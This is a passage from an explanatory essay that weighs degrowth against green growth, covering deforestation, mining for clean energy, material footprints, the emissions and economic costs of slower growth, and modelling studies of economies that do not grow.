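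The successes had side effects. The gases that replaced CFCs in fridges are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Sulphur particles reflect sunlight, so cleaning them up has exposed some of the warming they had offset.

Farming lacks most of these advantages. The world has more than 500 million farms, and installing filters can't restore cleared forest. Brazil nevertheless cut yearly deforestation in the Amazon by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, while its soy and beef output grew. Officials used satellite alerts to find illegal clearing, created reserves and cut off credit to offending districts. Large soy traders agreed not to buy from newly cleared land. Some clearing moved to the neighbouring savannah. Amazon losses rose again when the government relaxed enforcement, then fell after 2022, when a new government restored it. Such campaigns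 helped reduce global land-use emissions over the past decade.

Changing diets could free far more land. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek (2018) estimated that the world could feed itself on about a quarter of today's farmland if nobody ate animal products. This is an extreme case, but it shows that diet affects wild species far more than the size of the economy does. A country could halve its beef consumption with little effect on its GDP, and ending growth wouldn't necessarily reduce how much beef its people eat.

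### Does clean energy need more mining than it saves?

Critics expect clean energy to solve one environmental problem while creating others, as the CFC substitutes did. EEB's *Decoupling Debunked* (2019), a review that Parrique led for a network of European environmental groups, lists such "problem shifting" among its reasons for doubting green growth. Solar panels, batteries and power lines need copper, lithium and other metals, which have to be mined. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that under governments' stated policies, demand for critical minerals will almost double by 2040 and demand for lithium will more than triple.

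However, fossil fuels need far more digging. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) compares how much material companies move to produce each, under three scenarios. The first assumes only the policies already in force, the second adds those governments have announced, and the third reaches net zero in 2050.

| Billion tonnes extracted | 2024 | 2035, current policies | 2035, stated policies | 2035, net zero |
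|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 69 | 60 | 53 | 25 |
| Critical minerals | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Change in total for all fossil fuels and critical minerals | – | Slight fall | Down more than 10% | Down more than 40% |

The totals make fossil fuels look somewhat worse than they are because they include water. Producing a tonne of oil brings up nearly six tonnes of water and other by-products, Energi Media reports, and much of the water goes back underground. But the conclusion holds even without oil and gas, because coal extraction falls by 44 billion tonnes in the net-zero scenario while mineral extraction rises by 5 billion.

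A rough calculation for one gigawatt-hour of electricity shows why the gap is so wide. A coal plant burns about 400 tonnes of coal to generate it, and at seven tonnes of material for each tonne of coal, miners move about 2,800 tonnes. A megawatt of solar panels contains about 2.8 tonnes of copper and generates about 35 gigawatt-hours in 25 years, so it needs about 80 kilograms of copper per gigawatt-hour. By the IEA's figures, copper miners move roughly 300 tonnes of material for each tonne of metal, which comes to 24 tonnes per gigawatt-hour. Including other metals, batteries and new power lines would have to raise that more than a hundredfold to match coal. Solar's figure will rise as companies exhaust the richest ores, but it is still far below coal's.

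Other estimates agree. In *Energy transition will require substantially less mining than the current fossil system*, Nijnens, Behrens and colleagues (2023) reached that conclusion for the IEA's net-zero scenario, the IEA pathway that needs the most minerals. They counted ore but not waste rock, which miners remove to reach the ore. Ritchie, in *The low-carbon energy transition will need less mining than fossil fuels*, included waste rock and found that the overall result still held. Concrete and steel make up most of the weight of wind, solar and nuclear plants, as Our World in Data shows, and wind needs the most because of its foundations.

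Recyclers can also recover the copper and lithium from a dead battery for reuse, whereas coal can be burned only once. Under stated policies, the IEA expects recycled batteries to meet 10 to 20% of lithium and nickel demand and over 30% of cobalt demand by 2050.

Clean energy also takes land, but not much unless it comes from crops. Solar farms generating all of today's electricity would cover an area equal to roughly 1% of the world's farmland. Crops grown for fuel need dozens of times as much land for the same energy, so a climate plan that relies heavily on them would exchange one harm for another.

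### Who bears the damage from mines

A global saving in tonnes does not help people who live beside a new mine. PBL's *Environmental impacts of extraction and processing of raw materials* (2024) describes how companies pump groundwater to keep mines dry and use more water to process the ore. The leftover sludge, called tailings, sits behind dams and can leak heavy metals and radioactive elements. Mining takes less land than farming or logging, but the damage is severe and long-lasting. About half of the world's lithium and copper comes from areas that are already short of water.

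In February 2025 a tailings dam at a copper mine in Zambia failed and spilled acidic waste into a tributary of the Kafue, which supplies water to much of the country's population. Fish died for a long way downstream, and the city of Kitwe shut off its water supply. In 2022 John Owen and colleagues found that 54% of mining projects for energy-transition minerals lay on or near indigenous peoples' land.

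Coal and oil also cause mining deaths, spills and dirty air, and outdoor air pollution, partly from fossil fuels, kills about 4.5 million people a year. Clean energy reduces the total harm, but the benefits and harms often fall on different places. Closing a German coal mine, for example, does nothing for a village in Zambia. Not all of the new mining is for clean energy. According to the IEA, electric vehicles accounted for only about 320 million of the 8 billion tonnes of ore in 2024, and Eco-Business' *Critical minerals race goes far beyond green energy* reports that much of the extraction serves other industries.

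Stricter rules on water and tailings would help, and so would using less metal. In *Demand-side strategies key for mitigating material impacts of energy transitions*, Creutzig, Simoes and colleagues (2024) agree that a clean energy system will probably need less mining overall, but argue that reducing demand is essential to limit the remaining damage. A small electric car with a 40-kilowatt-hour battery needs less than half the lithium of a large one with a 90-kilowatt-hour battery, and a bus passenger needs much less than either.

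### Are tonnes a good measure of harm?

The main objection to the material footprint is that it adds up very different materials by weight. The world extracts tens of billions of tonnes of sand and gravel a year and a few thousand tonnes of mercury, a potent nerve poison. If mercury mining doubled, the footprint would not visibly change. The Breakthrough Institute's *Decoupling or Degrowth?*, its first reply to Hickel, argues that reducing every environmental problem to one footprint does not help solve any of them. Its follow-up, *Green Growth Is Still Possible*, disputes his view that protecting the environment requires slower growth.

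The 50-billion-tonne limit is open to the same criticism. Researchers proposed it as a cautious target, close to what the world extracted around 2000. Nobody has measured a damage threshold at that level, and the harm from extracting more would depend on whether the extra tonnes were gravel or coal.

Hickel and Kallis concede that weight is a poor guide to the harm of any single material, but argue that total weight is still informative because countries that use more materials tend to do more damage. They rely on Ester van der Voet and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.73 between countries' material use and their environmental impact. Zoran Steinmann and colleagues (2017) studied nearly 1,000 products and found that four footprints (energy, materials, land and water) together explained more than 90% of the differences in damage to health and wildlife.

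The correlations justify using the footprint as a rough warning, but they compare countries or products at a given time, so they do not show that damage must rise when tonnage does. China's coal use rose by half while its sulphur pollution fell by three-quarters, and ending gravel quarrying in a country would save few species. The Steinmann result also depends on four measures together, including land, which matters most for wildlife.

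Hickel and Kallis have a stronger case that total material use rises with growth. Global extraction has never fallen for long while the world economy grew, and extracting and processing materials causes more than 60% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the International Resource Panel. Clean energy would prevent much of that harm without reducing the amount of sand extracted. For the remaining harm, limits on the damage itself, such as the area of forest that farmers may clear or the water that a mine may take, give more protection than limits on the weight of materials. Growth makes such limits harder to keep, because more buyers compete for the same land and water.

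## How much would slower growth cut emissions?

Slower growth cuts emissions because people make, heat and transport less. The size of the cut depends on which countries slow down, how dirty their energy still is, and what people stop buying.

### The arithmetic

If world economic growth fell from 3% a year to zero, carbon intensity would have to fall by 5.8% a year instead of 8.5% on the UN's lowest-overshoot path, a rate about a third lower. On the path to a 1.9°C peak, the required rate would be about half as high.

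Degrowth advocates want only rich countries to stop growing, which would have a much smaller effect. Advanced economies emit about 30% of the CO2 from energy and have been growing by about 1.8% a year. If they stopped growing, annual growth in world emissions would be about half a percentage point lower (0.3 × 1.8%). On the lowest-overshoot path, that would reduce the requirement from 8.5% to about 8%. If rich economies shrank by 3% a year instead, the requirement would fall to about 7%. Counting the emissions from producing their imports raises rich countries' share to a little over a third, and the effect rises in proportion.

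Rich countries emit about 11.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from energy. Suppose their carbon intensity keeps falling by 3% a year until 2050. If their economies stopped growing in 2027, they would emit about 44 billion tonnes less over the 24 years to 2050 than if they grew by 1.8% a year. That is one year of current world emissions, or about 0.02°C of warming. If their economies shrank by 2% a year, they would emit about 81 billion tonnes less, which would avoid 0.04°C of warming. If carbon intensity fell by 6% a year, ending growth would cut emissions by only 27 billion tonnes, because each unit of lost output would have emitted less CO2.

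These sums assume that a slower economy buys the same mix of goods and cleans up its energy at the same pace.

### What happened when economies shrank

| Episode | Change in GDP | Change in fossil CO2 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1990–1998 | About −40% | About −40% | GDP nearly doubled by 2008, while CO2 rose by little more than a tenth |
| World, 2009 | About −1% | −1.4% | CO2 rose by 5.9% in 2010 |
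| World, 2020 | About −3% | −5.7% | CO2 rose by about 5% in 2021 |

Russia's emissions stayed low after the economy recovered because many of the Soviet Union's wasteful heavy industries never recovered. Emissions rebounded after the other two contractions because the economy's equipment had not changed. A contraction seems to have a lasting effect on emissions only if it changes what the economy produces.

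In *Asymmetric effects of economic growth and decline on CO2 emissions* (2012), York found that emissions per person rose by 0.73% for each 1% rise in income but fell by only 0.43% for each 1% drop. York attributes the difference to roads, houses and machines that are built during growth and stay in use when incomes fall. Paul Burke, Md Shahiduzzaman and David Stern (2015) found no strong evidence of this difference within single years, though it appeared over longer periods. If York is right, a rich economy that shrank by 3% a year would cut its emissions by only about 1.3% a year, before counting any gains from cleaner technology.

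An economic contraction does not have to stop the spread of clean energy. In 2020, when the global economy shrank, the world added about 45% more renewable capacity than in 2019, partly because Chinese developers were hurrying to meet subsidy deadlines.

### A planned reduction instead of a recession

Degrowth advocates reject these episodes as evidence for or against their policy. In *A response to the World Inequality Lab*, Parrique summarises Hickel's distinction between planned, selective degrowth and a recession. In a recession, households and companies cut whatever they can most easily postpone, whether that is a flight or a new heat pump.

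Parrique cites a 2023 calculation by Rikard Warlenius that rich economies would have to shrink by more than 90% to meet the 2°C target. Warlenius concluded that green growth was the better option.

Degrowth advocates prefer models that start with particular policies and calculate their effect on GDP. François Briens (2015) modelled a France where people eat 70 to 95% fewer animal products, 20 to 30 people share each car, and long-distance travel falls by four-fifths. In his model, GDP falls by 50% and the carbon footprint by 79% between 2010 and 2060, so carbon per unit of GDP falls by 58%.

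Mihci and Attar (2026) modelled six countries, including the United States, China and Germany, from 2022 to 2032. In their main scenario, governments shrink inessential high-emission industries, cut working hours by a quarter without loss of pay and guarantee incomes. Greenhouse gas emissions fall by 56% and GDP by 27%. Emissions per unit of GDP therefore fall by about 5% a year, roughly as fast as the UK's carbon intensity fell in its best years.

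In models, choosing which industries to shrink thus roughly doubles the emissions saved for each percentage point of lost GDP. No country has tried such a programme. Mihci and Attar used an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others. Such models usually assume these patterns change little, so they can miss how people respond to new prices. If households that can no longer buy one polluting product spend the money on another, emissions will fall by less than modelled.

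### Scenarios with low growth or low demand

Most modelled climate pathways assume growth throughout the century, even in rich countries (Edwards, 2025), so they can do little to answer this question. None of the 222 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C included a shrinking world economy. *A broader landscape of post-growth pathways* (Pérez-Sánchez and Slameršak, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of alternatives, most of them from the past five years, that model whole economies with features such as limits on resources, low consumption or greater equality.

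*1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways* (Keyßer and Lenzen, 2021) is the best-known comparison. Keyßer and Lenzen built a simple model of fuels, energy and CO2, and designed 18 scenarios, nearly all of which use up the same carbon budget of 580 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2018 onwards. That budget gives an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100. The scenarios differ in how fast energy use per unit of GDP falls, how fast renewables grow and how much CO2 people remove from the air.

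| Scenario | World GDP, 2020–2040 | Fall in energy per unit of GDP | Renewables in 2050, compared with 2019 | CO2 removed by 2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for decent living only | −4% a year | Low | 11 times | 32 |
| Degrowth | −0.5% a year | Low | 25 times | 143 |
| Growth with very efficient energy use | +2.4% a year | High | 24 times | 98 |
| Growth with the IPCC's median energy demand | +2.3% a year | Medium | 52 times | 117 |
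| Fast growth | +3.5% a year | Medium | 43 times | 481 |

"Low" means less than 1.45% a year, within the range of the past 30 years, and "high" means more than 3%. Keyßer and Lenzen conclude that degrowth relies least on technology doing things it has never done, though they accept that it faces much greater political obstacles.

The degrowth scenario and the very efficient growth scenario use about the same amount of energy, so they need almost the same expansion of renewables. Low energy demand protects the climate in both. GDP falls in the degrowth scenario because Keyßer and Lenzen calculated it from energy use, assuming that energy per unit of GDP would improve only as fast as it had since 1969. Their model does not test that assumption.

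The degrowth scenario assumes that energy use per unit of GDP falls slowly. The arguments for this are the rebound effect and studies in which cheap, efficient energy is itself a cause of growth. However, the European Union used about a fifth less primary energy in 2023 than in 2006, while its economy grew by about a fifth. Its energy use per unit of GDP therefore fell by roughly 2.4% a year, faster than the degrowth scenario assumes but slower than the very efficient scenario needs. Part of that fall came from moving industry abroad.

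Even the degrowth scenario exceeds the carbon budget of 580 billion tonnes by 134 billion tonnes before carbon removal brings the total back within it. A version with almost no removal needs renewables to grow 27-fold. The world has since emitted more than half of that budget, so none of these pathways can still be followed as modelled. The results for 2°C are more useful now. A world economy with zero growth could stay within a budget of 1,170 billion tonnes, with no net removal, if energy efficiency and renewables improved at close to historical rates.

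### Low demand without lower GDP

*A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 degrees C target* (Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes a future in which energy use falls by about 40% between 2020 and 2050, to 245 exajoules a year, while GDP follows its historical trend. Travel in the Global South still more than doubles, and the number of household devices there almost triples.

The savings come from using machines and buildings better. If each car carries 25% more people and is on the road 75% longer each day, half as many cars can provide the same city travel. Everyone has about 30 square metres of living space, so homes in poor countries get larger and those in rich countries get somewhat smaller. Builders renovate 3% of rich countries' homes a year, twice the usual rate. Industry produces nearly 20% less material by weight, because people share products and manufacturers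 make them lighter.

This scenario stays within a budget of 390 billion tonnes from 2020 without any carbon capture or removal by machines, but it depends on growing forests to absorb 168 billion tonnes by 2100. Grubler and colleagues found that it would still meet its target if energy demand were up to 50% higher. Energy supply needs two to three times less investment than in other 1.5°C scenarios, but they did not estimate the cost of renovating homes and replacing equipment.

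If GDP grows by 2.4% a year while energy use falls by 40% over 30 years, energy per unit of GDP must fall by about 4% a year. It fell by about 1.7% in 2025. In 2023 governments promised to raise the rate to 4% by 2030, but they are far behind. Hickel calls the scenario of growing GDP and falling energy use degrowth in disguise, because he thinks GDP would fall if energy use fell that far. Grubler and colleagues call the rebound effect the "big economic elephant in the room" and suggest that governments raise energy taxes as efficiency improves, so that driving or heating never becomes cheaper.

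Newer studies combine low growth with detailed climate policy. In 2024, Aljoša Slameršak and colleagues, including Kallis, compared moderate and strong policies under high and low growth. They found that low growth reduced the need for record rates of construction and efficiency gains. They also warned that low growth usually comes with recession, which could make the transition harder to finance.

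In *Does the climate challenge justify degrowth?*, Grimaud, Lafforgue and Rougé (2026) calculate the best possible growth path and find that climate damage may justify letting output shrink at first. This is more likely when fossil fuels are plentiful. In every case they examined, output grows in the long run.

### The Global Justice Report

The World Inequality Lab, a research group co-directed by the economist Thomas Piketty, modelled sufficiency and lower GDP together up to 2100. *Defining the Target*, a chapter of the lab's 2026 plan for global equality, starts from a scenario called Sustainable Convergence, in which every country reaches a GDP of €60,000 per person by 2100, about the level of the richest countries today. Rich economies therefore grow by no more than 0.5% a year, and the poorest by 3 to 4%.

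In 2100, employed people work about 1,000 hours a year instead of 2,100. Spending shifts towards education, health and culture, so the share going to food, housing, manufactured goods, energy and transport falls from 53% to 35%. Governments ban deforestation and let forests expand by about 700 million hectares, mostly on land where cattle graze now. Red meat consumption falls by a factor of about 4.5 in North America and 2.5 in Western Europe.

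The lab compares this with two futures in which people do not work less or change what they buy. In one, every country reaches €120,000 per person. In the other, the average is €101,000 per person, but poor countries stay far behind. The lab combines each future with slow, intermediate and fast changes to the energy system. The slow version follows current policies, and the intermediate version roughly follows what governments have promised. In the fast version, all electricity is low-carbon by 2050 and fossil fuel use ends before 2100.

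| Warming in 2100 | Slow energy transition | Intermediate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two growth futures | 4.8–4.9°C | 4.1–4.2°C | 2.6°C |
| Sustainable Convergence | 3.3°C | 2.7°C | 1.8°C |

Changing the energy system lowers warming by more than 2°C in the growth futures, and sufficiency without that change lowers it by about 1.5°C. Warming stays below 2°C only when the two are combined. Compared with the €120,000 future under current policies, the energy transition provides about 55% of the emissions cuts in Sustainable Convergence and sufficiency about 44%. Sufficiency's share is made up of 26% from shorter working hours, which halve GDP compared with that future, 10% from changes in diet, and 8% from the shift in spending.

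Slower growth would probably save less in practice than the 26% figure. That figure is measured against a future that warms by 4.8°C, while UNEP expects about 2.8°C from current policies. In a dirtier economy, each euro of avoided output saves more carbon. The lab also assumes very little carbon capture, so steel, cement and cattle keep emitting in the growth scenarios even after energy is clean. If companies learn to clean up heavy industry, lower output will save less carbon.

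### Does sufficiency beat degrowth?

In *Global Justice Report*, Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) tested the full plan and then other income levels, all with the fast energy transition. They tested each level in two versions, one in which people change what they eat and buy ("sectoral change") and one in which they do not.

| GDP per person everywhere in 2100 | Without sectoral change | With sectoral change |
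|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | 1,945 billion tonnes, 2.2°C | 1,075 billion tonnes, 1.8°C |
| €45,000 | 1,733 billion tonnes, 2.1°C | 955 billion tonnes, 1.7°C |
| €30,000 | 1,494 billion tonnes, 2.0°C | 776 billion tonnes, 1.7°C |
| €15,000 | 1,198 billion tonnes, 1.9°C | 553 billion tonnes, 1.5°C |

The tonnes are total greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 to 2100. Chancel and colleagues point out that a world at €60,000 that changes its diet and spending warms by 1.8°C, while a world at €15,000 without those changes warms by 1.9°C. They conclude that targeted sufficiency can be more effective than large uniform degrowth.

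Parrique objects that the comparison is uneven because only one side includes sectoral change. When both include it, every lower income level produces fewer emissions than the €60,000 plan, and only the €15,000 world limits warming to 1.5°C. He adds that degrowth always includes changes in what the economy produces, so the version without them is closer to a very long recession. He also notes that world GDP per person still grows at the €30,000 and €45,000 levels and shrinks only at €15,000.

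Parrique is right about the comparison, but in the same table lower GDP adds little once people have changed what they buy. Sectoral change at €60,000 saves 870 billion tonnes. Then cutting GDP per person by three-quarters saves another 522 billion and lowers warming by another 0.3°C. By Parrique's figures, France's GDP per person would be 61% lower in 2100 than in 2020. Chancel and colleagues warn that this income level may be hard to combine with sectoral change, because people would have to eat much less.

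The uniform target also makes the table a poor test of what degrowth advocates propose. Lowering the target from €60,000 to €15,000 takes the same €45,000 from each person's income in 2100, wherever they live. Only about one person in seven would live in a country that is rich today, so most of the lost output would be growth forgone by poorer countries. A fairer test would cap incomes only in the rich countries, and the arithmetic above suggests that the extra cut in emissions would be small.

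Parrique's doubts about the €60,000 plan itself are stronger. The plan limits warming to 1.8°C only with the fast energy transition. With what governments have now promised, warming reaches 2.7°C, and Parrique argues that deeper cuts in demand would insure against that failure. He also doubts that the shift to services would reduce material use as much as the plan assumes. Norway already devotes about a third of its working hours to education and health, but its material footprint rose by 93% between 1992 and 2021, slightly more than its GDP. The lab itself found that material sectors' share of world spending, adjusted for changes in relative prices, had not fallen since 1970, so it does not expect markets to bring about the shift.

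### Which cuts in demand save most

In 2022 the IPCC estimated that changes in demand could cut emissions from buildings, land transport, food and other final uses by 40 to 70% by 2050, compared with current policies. These changes include switching to electric cars and insulating buildings better, as well as consuming less. Only some of them would lower GDP.

The effect on emissions depends on what people do with the money they save. According to the World Inequality Lab, services such as education, health and culture cause a quarter to a third as much greenhouse gas per euro as food, housing, manufactured goods, energy and transport. If a family spends €1,000 on music lessons instead of a flight, GDP stays the same and the emissions from that spending fall by roughly 70%. If its members skip the flight and work less, earning €1,000 less, those emissions disappear entirely, so lower GDP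 adds the last 30% or so. By the same figures, moving a tenth of the world's spending from material goods to services would cut emissions by about as much as reducing all spending by a tenth.

Producing less beef would cut emissions the most for the smallest loss of output. Cattle cause about 11% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and clearing land for them is the main cause of deforestation, which adds about 6%. Keeping a quarter fewer cattle would directly cut world emissions by nearly 3%, and by more if forests grew back. All farming makes up only about 4% of world GDP.

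Flying less can greatly cut an individual's emissions but has a smaller effect on the world total. Diana Ivanova and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the potential for climate change mitigation of consumption options*, estimated that skipping one long return flight cuts a person's emissions by about 1.7 tonnes a year, compared with about 2 tonnes for giving up a car and a little under 1 tonne for a vegan diet. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe (2020) found that 1% of the world's people cause half of the CO2 from commercial flights. If that 1% flew half as much, world CO2 would fall by about 0.6%, and fewer vapour trails would bring some further benefit. Airlines' revenue is a little under 1% of world GDP, so the economic loss would also be small, except in places that depend on tourism.

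SUVs emitted about 1 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2023, according to the IEA, and they use about a fifth more fuel than medium-sized cars. Replacing them all with medium-sized cars would save about 170 million tonnes, which is less than half a percent of global CO2 from energy and far less than electric cars would save.

Living space is harder to cut, and cutting it would lower GDP more. Someone who moves from 40 square metres to 30 needs about a quarter less heating, but housing stock changes slowly. Housing also makes up more than a tenth of GDP in countries such as the United States, because statisticians count the rent that homeowners would otherwise pay. If people chose smaller homes, GDP would be noticeably lower even if they were just as comfortable.

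The consumption of the rich is the largest target for cuts. Lucas Chancel (2022) estimated in *Global carbon inequality over 1990–2019* that the highest-emitting 10% of people cause 48% of emissions. If they halved their emissions, the world total would fall by 24%, the entire cut that the 1.9°C path requires by 2035. This group includes many people in rich countries with ordinary professional salaries. Most emissions of the top 1% come from the companies they invest in, so cleaning up those companies would reduce emissions more than limiting what their owners buy.

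The richest tenth of people by income cause about half of the world's emissions, but they also receive about half of its income, so their emissions per euro are about average. Taxing them and giving the money to poorer people would therefore save little carbon by itself, because poorer people would spend much of it on food, fuel and heating. The tax would save more if governments used the money to insulate homes or run buses.

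## What would slower growth cost, and could it be carried out?

If rich economies stopped growing in 2027, they would avoid emitting 44 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2050. Their GDP in 2050 would be about a third lower than if they had grown by 1.8% a year. Over the whole period they would give up some $435 trillion of output, or about $10,000 for each tonne avoided. The more expensive ways of taking CO2 out of the air cost around $1,000 a tonne, about a tenth as much.

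That comparison counts every dollar of output as equally valuable. Degrowth advocates argue that much of what rich countries produce adds little to people's lives, and that producing less would give people more free time. They would also cut the dirtiest production first. In models, this roughly doubles the emissions saved for each point of lost GDP. The cost would still be thousands of dollars per tonne of emissions avoided, so their case depends on the lost output being worth little to those who lose it, or on benefits beyond the climate. It also depends on whether jobs, pensions and public budgets can be sustained without growth.

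### What depends on growth

Employment depends on growth because workers become more productive. If they produce 1% more per hour each year and total output stays level, employers need about 1% fewer hours each year. After ten years, either about one job in ten has gone or the working week has shortened from 35 hours to 32. Weekly pay can stay the same because workers earn more per hour. If output shrinks by 2% a year, the week has to fall to about 26 hours after ten years to keep everyone employed, and weekly pay falls by about 18%.

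Sharing work is harder in practice. France cut its legal working week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000. Its statistics office credited the reform with about 350,000 jobs, but the government had also cut employers' payroll taxes. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá (2008) found no gain in total employment.

Public debt is easier to manage when GDP grows. Suppose a government owes as much as the country produces in a year and pays 3% interest. If real GDP grows by 2% and prices rise by 2%, GDP grows by about 4% in money terms. The government can then spend about 1% of GDP more than it collects, before interest, without its debt rising relative to GDP. With the same inflation but no real growth, it has to collect about 1% of GDP more than it spends. If real GDP shrinks by 2% a year, it has to collect about 3% of GDP more than it spends.

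Growth also offsets the cost of an ageing population. Suppose a pension is worth half the average wage. With three workers for each pensioner, workers pay 17% of their wages towards pensions, and with two they pay 25%. If that change takes 25 years and wages grow by 1.5% a year, take-home pay still rises by 31%. Without wage growth, it falls by 10%.

Companies invest mostly because they expect to sell more. When sales are flat, they only need to replace worn-out machines and buildings, so they order fewer new ones. The people who make them then earn and spend less, which can turn a planned slowdown into a recession. Lower expected profits also reduce share prices, which hurts anyone whose pension fund owns shares. Interest payments may be less of a problem than critics of growth once thought. The ecological economists Tim Jackson and Peter Victor showed in a 2015 model that an economy can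 pay interest on its debts without growing if lenders spend what they receive.

Japan shows that an economy can cope with very slow growth for a long time. From the early 1990s to 2019 it grew by around 1% a year, and unemployment never reached 6%. Public debt rose to more than twice GDP, a debt the government could afford because interest rates were close to zero. Japan is not a test of degrowth, however, because its governments spent those decades trying to raise growth.

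### Can a model economy stay stable without growth?

Jackson and Victor later built LowGrow SFC, a model of the Canadian economy. "SFC" means stock-flow consistent. The model counts every payment as someone else's income and records every loan in both the lender's and the borrower's accounts, so all money is accounted for. *The Transition to a Sustainable Prosperity* (2020) uses it to compare three futures from 2017 to 2067. The first continues current trends. The second adds a carbon price on electricity and electrifies road and rail transport. The third also includes net-zero emissions, a shift from ordinary to green investment, larger payments to poorer households, shorter working hours and slower population growth.

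Growth falls to zero in the third future, while social and environmental conditions improve. Growth is also slower in the second future than in the first, so even ordinary climate policy slows growth somewhat in this model. Jackson and Victor judge success with an index they designed. It combines GDP per person with inequality, working hours, unemployment, household and government debt, and environmental damage (Victor, 2020, *No growth by design*). Shorter hours raise the score directly, so someone who would prefer the income could reasonably weigh the same results differently.

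An earlier version of the model shows how much the accompanying policies matter. In his 2008 book *Managing Without Growth*, Victor first switched off the sources of growth and changed nothing else, and unemployment, poverty and public debt soared. He then phased growth out, with shorter hours, a carbon tax and help for the poor. By 2035 in that scenario, unemployment was about 4% and poverty had roughly halved, but greenhouse gas emissions had fallen slowly, to 31% below their 2005 level.

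D'Alessandro's team at the University of Pisa modelled France more closely. In *Feasible Alternatives to Green Growth* (2020), D’Alessandro, Cieplinski and colleagues introduced three sets of policies in 2019 and followed them to 2050:

- Green Growth expands renewable power and electric heating and transport, taxes the carbon in imports at up to €188 a tonne, and subsidises energy efficiency and labour-saving innovation.
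- Policies for Social Equity keeps the energy policies but drops the subsidy for labour-saving technology. It shortens the working week from 35 to 30 hours within five years, and a job guarantee hires up to 300,000 people a year for public services and home insulation.
- Degrowth adds lower consumption, lower exports and a wealth tax.

| France in 2050 | No new policy | Green Growth | Social Equity | Degrowth |
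|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, as a share of 1990 | 45% | 23% | 23% | 18% |
| Yearly GDP growth | About 1% | About 1% | About 1% | −0.7% |
| Unemployment | 11.4% | 13% | 2% | 7% |
| Income inequality (Gini, 0 to 100) | 34.3 | 35.2 | About 28 | 23.9 |
| Public deficit, share of GDP | 0.7% | 1.5% | Over 3% | Over 3%, rising fast |

Most of the social gains in the table come without shrinking the economy. The Social Equity policies cut emissions as much as Green Growth does and nearly eliminate unemployment, while GDP keeps growing. Degrowth reduces inequality further and cuts emissions by another 5 points, but unemployment is higher and the deficit climbs after 2040 because GDP is shrinking. D'Alessandro and colleagues consider larger deficits acceptable to avoid social unrest. The ecological economist Daniel O'Neill suggests in a commentary, *Beyond Green Growth*, that central banks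 could create money to cover part of the cost. Creating money can raise prices when the supply of goods is shrinking, as it would be in a degrowing economy.

The comparison depends on two assumptions. The Green Growth scenario produces unemployment because the modellers paired it with subsidies for machines that replace workers, which a green-growth government need not offer. The Degrowth scenario simply assumes that people consume less, and the modellers acknowledge that this is not a policy. The model can therefore show what happens after people cut back, but not how a government would get them to do it.

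*Modelling degrowth policies with system dynamics* (2026), a Swedish study by Zwetsloot, Collste and colleagues, simulates seven policies from 2026 to 2050, including a fossil fuel phase-out, the closure of harmful industries, a maximum income and a universal basic income. In the simulation, working hours fall by about 45%, from 40 a week to 22, for example. The Millennium Institute, whose model the study used, reports in its summary, *What would degrowth actually look like?*, that fossil CO2 falls by roughly 89% by 2050. At first the poorer 70% of people gain income, and the richest lose a great deal.

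The policies work only as a set. Closing industries alone raises unemployment, a basic income alone is unaffordable, and shorter working hours alone do too little for the environment. Even with the full set, tax revenue later falls with GDP and government debt grows. Sweden could also phase out fossil fuels while its economy grew, so the study does not show how much of the 89% depends on degrowth.

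In both the French and the Swedish models, unemployment is manageable and public finance is the main problem. The results also depend on how people are assumed to behave, and nobody can yet check the models against real events. A maximum income or a wealth tax in one country could drive people and money abroad, and investors might sell their shares as soon as a government announced the plan.

Milder programmes cost far less. France's environment agency, ADEME, modelled a sufficiency scenario in which people travel 26% less and use cars 55% less. Parrique reports that under this scenario GDP shrinks for almost a decade and then grows again. In 2050 it is 5.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of about four years' growth.

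### Would a world without growth trap the poor?

The economist Branko Milanovic, who studies global inequality, makes the best-known moral objection to ending growth. He argues that if world output stays fixed, poor people can become richer only if others become poorer by the same amount. In a 2017 essay he calculated that about 86% of people in rich countries have incomes above the world average, so equalising incomes at that average would mean cutting theirs.

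World GDP is currently about $25,000 per person, after adjusting for price differences between countries. The 1.1 billion people in advanced economies average about $75,000, and the other 7.1 billion about $17,000. If everyone had the world average, GDP per person in advanced economies would fall by two-thirds. Raising the poorer group's average by only a fifth would take 30% of advanced economies' GDP.

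If the world's current output were shared equally, people would still be poor by American standards. Household surveys put the average person's spending at roughly $20 a day, which is less than GDP per person because GDP also includes investment and public services. The official American poverty line for a family of four works out at about $22 per person a day.

However, the size of the cuts depends heavily on what counts as poverty. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they are an average of $1 a day short, closing the gap would take about $300 billion a year, less than half a percent of rich countries' GDP, provided that every dollar reached the right person. Giving everyone a standard of living that a Dane or a Canadian would accept requires world growth or large sacrifices, but ending extreme poverty does not.

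Most degrowth advocates, however, would not hold world output fixed. If poor countries doubled their GDP per person while rich countries cut theirs by a third, world output would be almost 50% larger than today. The effect on the climate would therefore still depend on how cleanly poor countries grew.

In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan (2024) reply to the poverty argument by measuring needs in energy and materials instead of money. Decent living, as they define it, includes nutritious food, 60 square metres of housing for a family of four, heating and cooling, health care, schooling, a fridge, a phone and several thousand kilometres of travel a year. They estimate that providing this to 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and resources the world uses now, leaving the rest for further comforts, science and public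 buildings.

The 30% estimate assumes efficient homes and machines everywhere, including in countries that have yet to build them. It also leaves little room for unequal consumption. Joel Millward-Hopkins (2022), whose earlier work supplied much of the energy estimate, found that with inequality like today's, bringing the poorest up to a decent standard of living could take twice as much energy, which would raise the 30% to 60%. Johan Vélez-Henao and Stefan Pauliuk (2023) estimated that a decent standard of living requires about 6 tonnes of materials per person a year. For 8.5 billion people, that is 51 billion tonnes, nearly half of current extraction.

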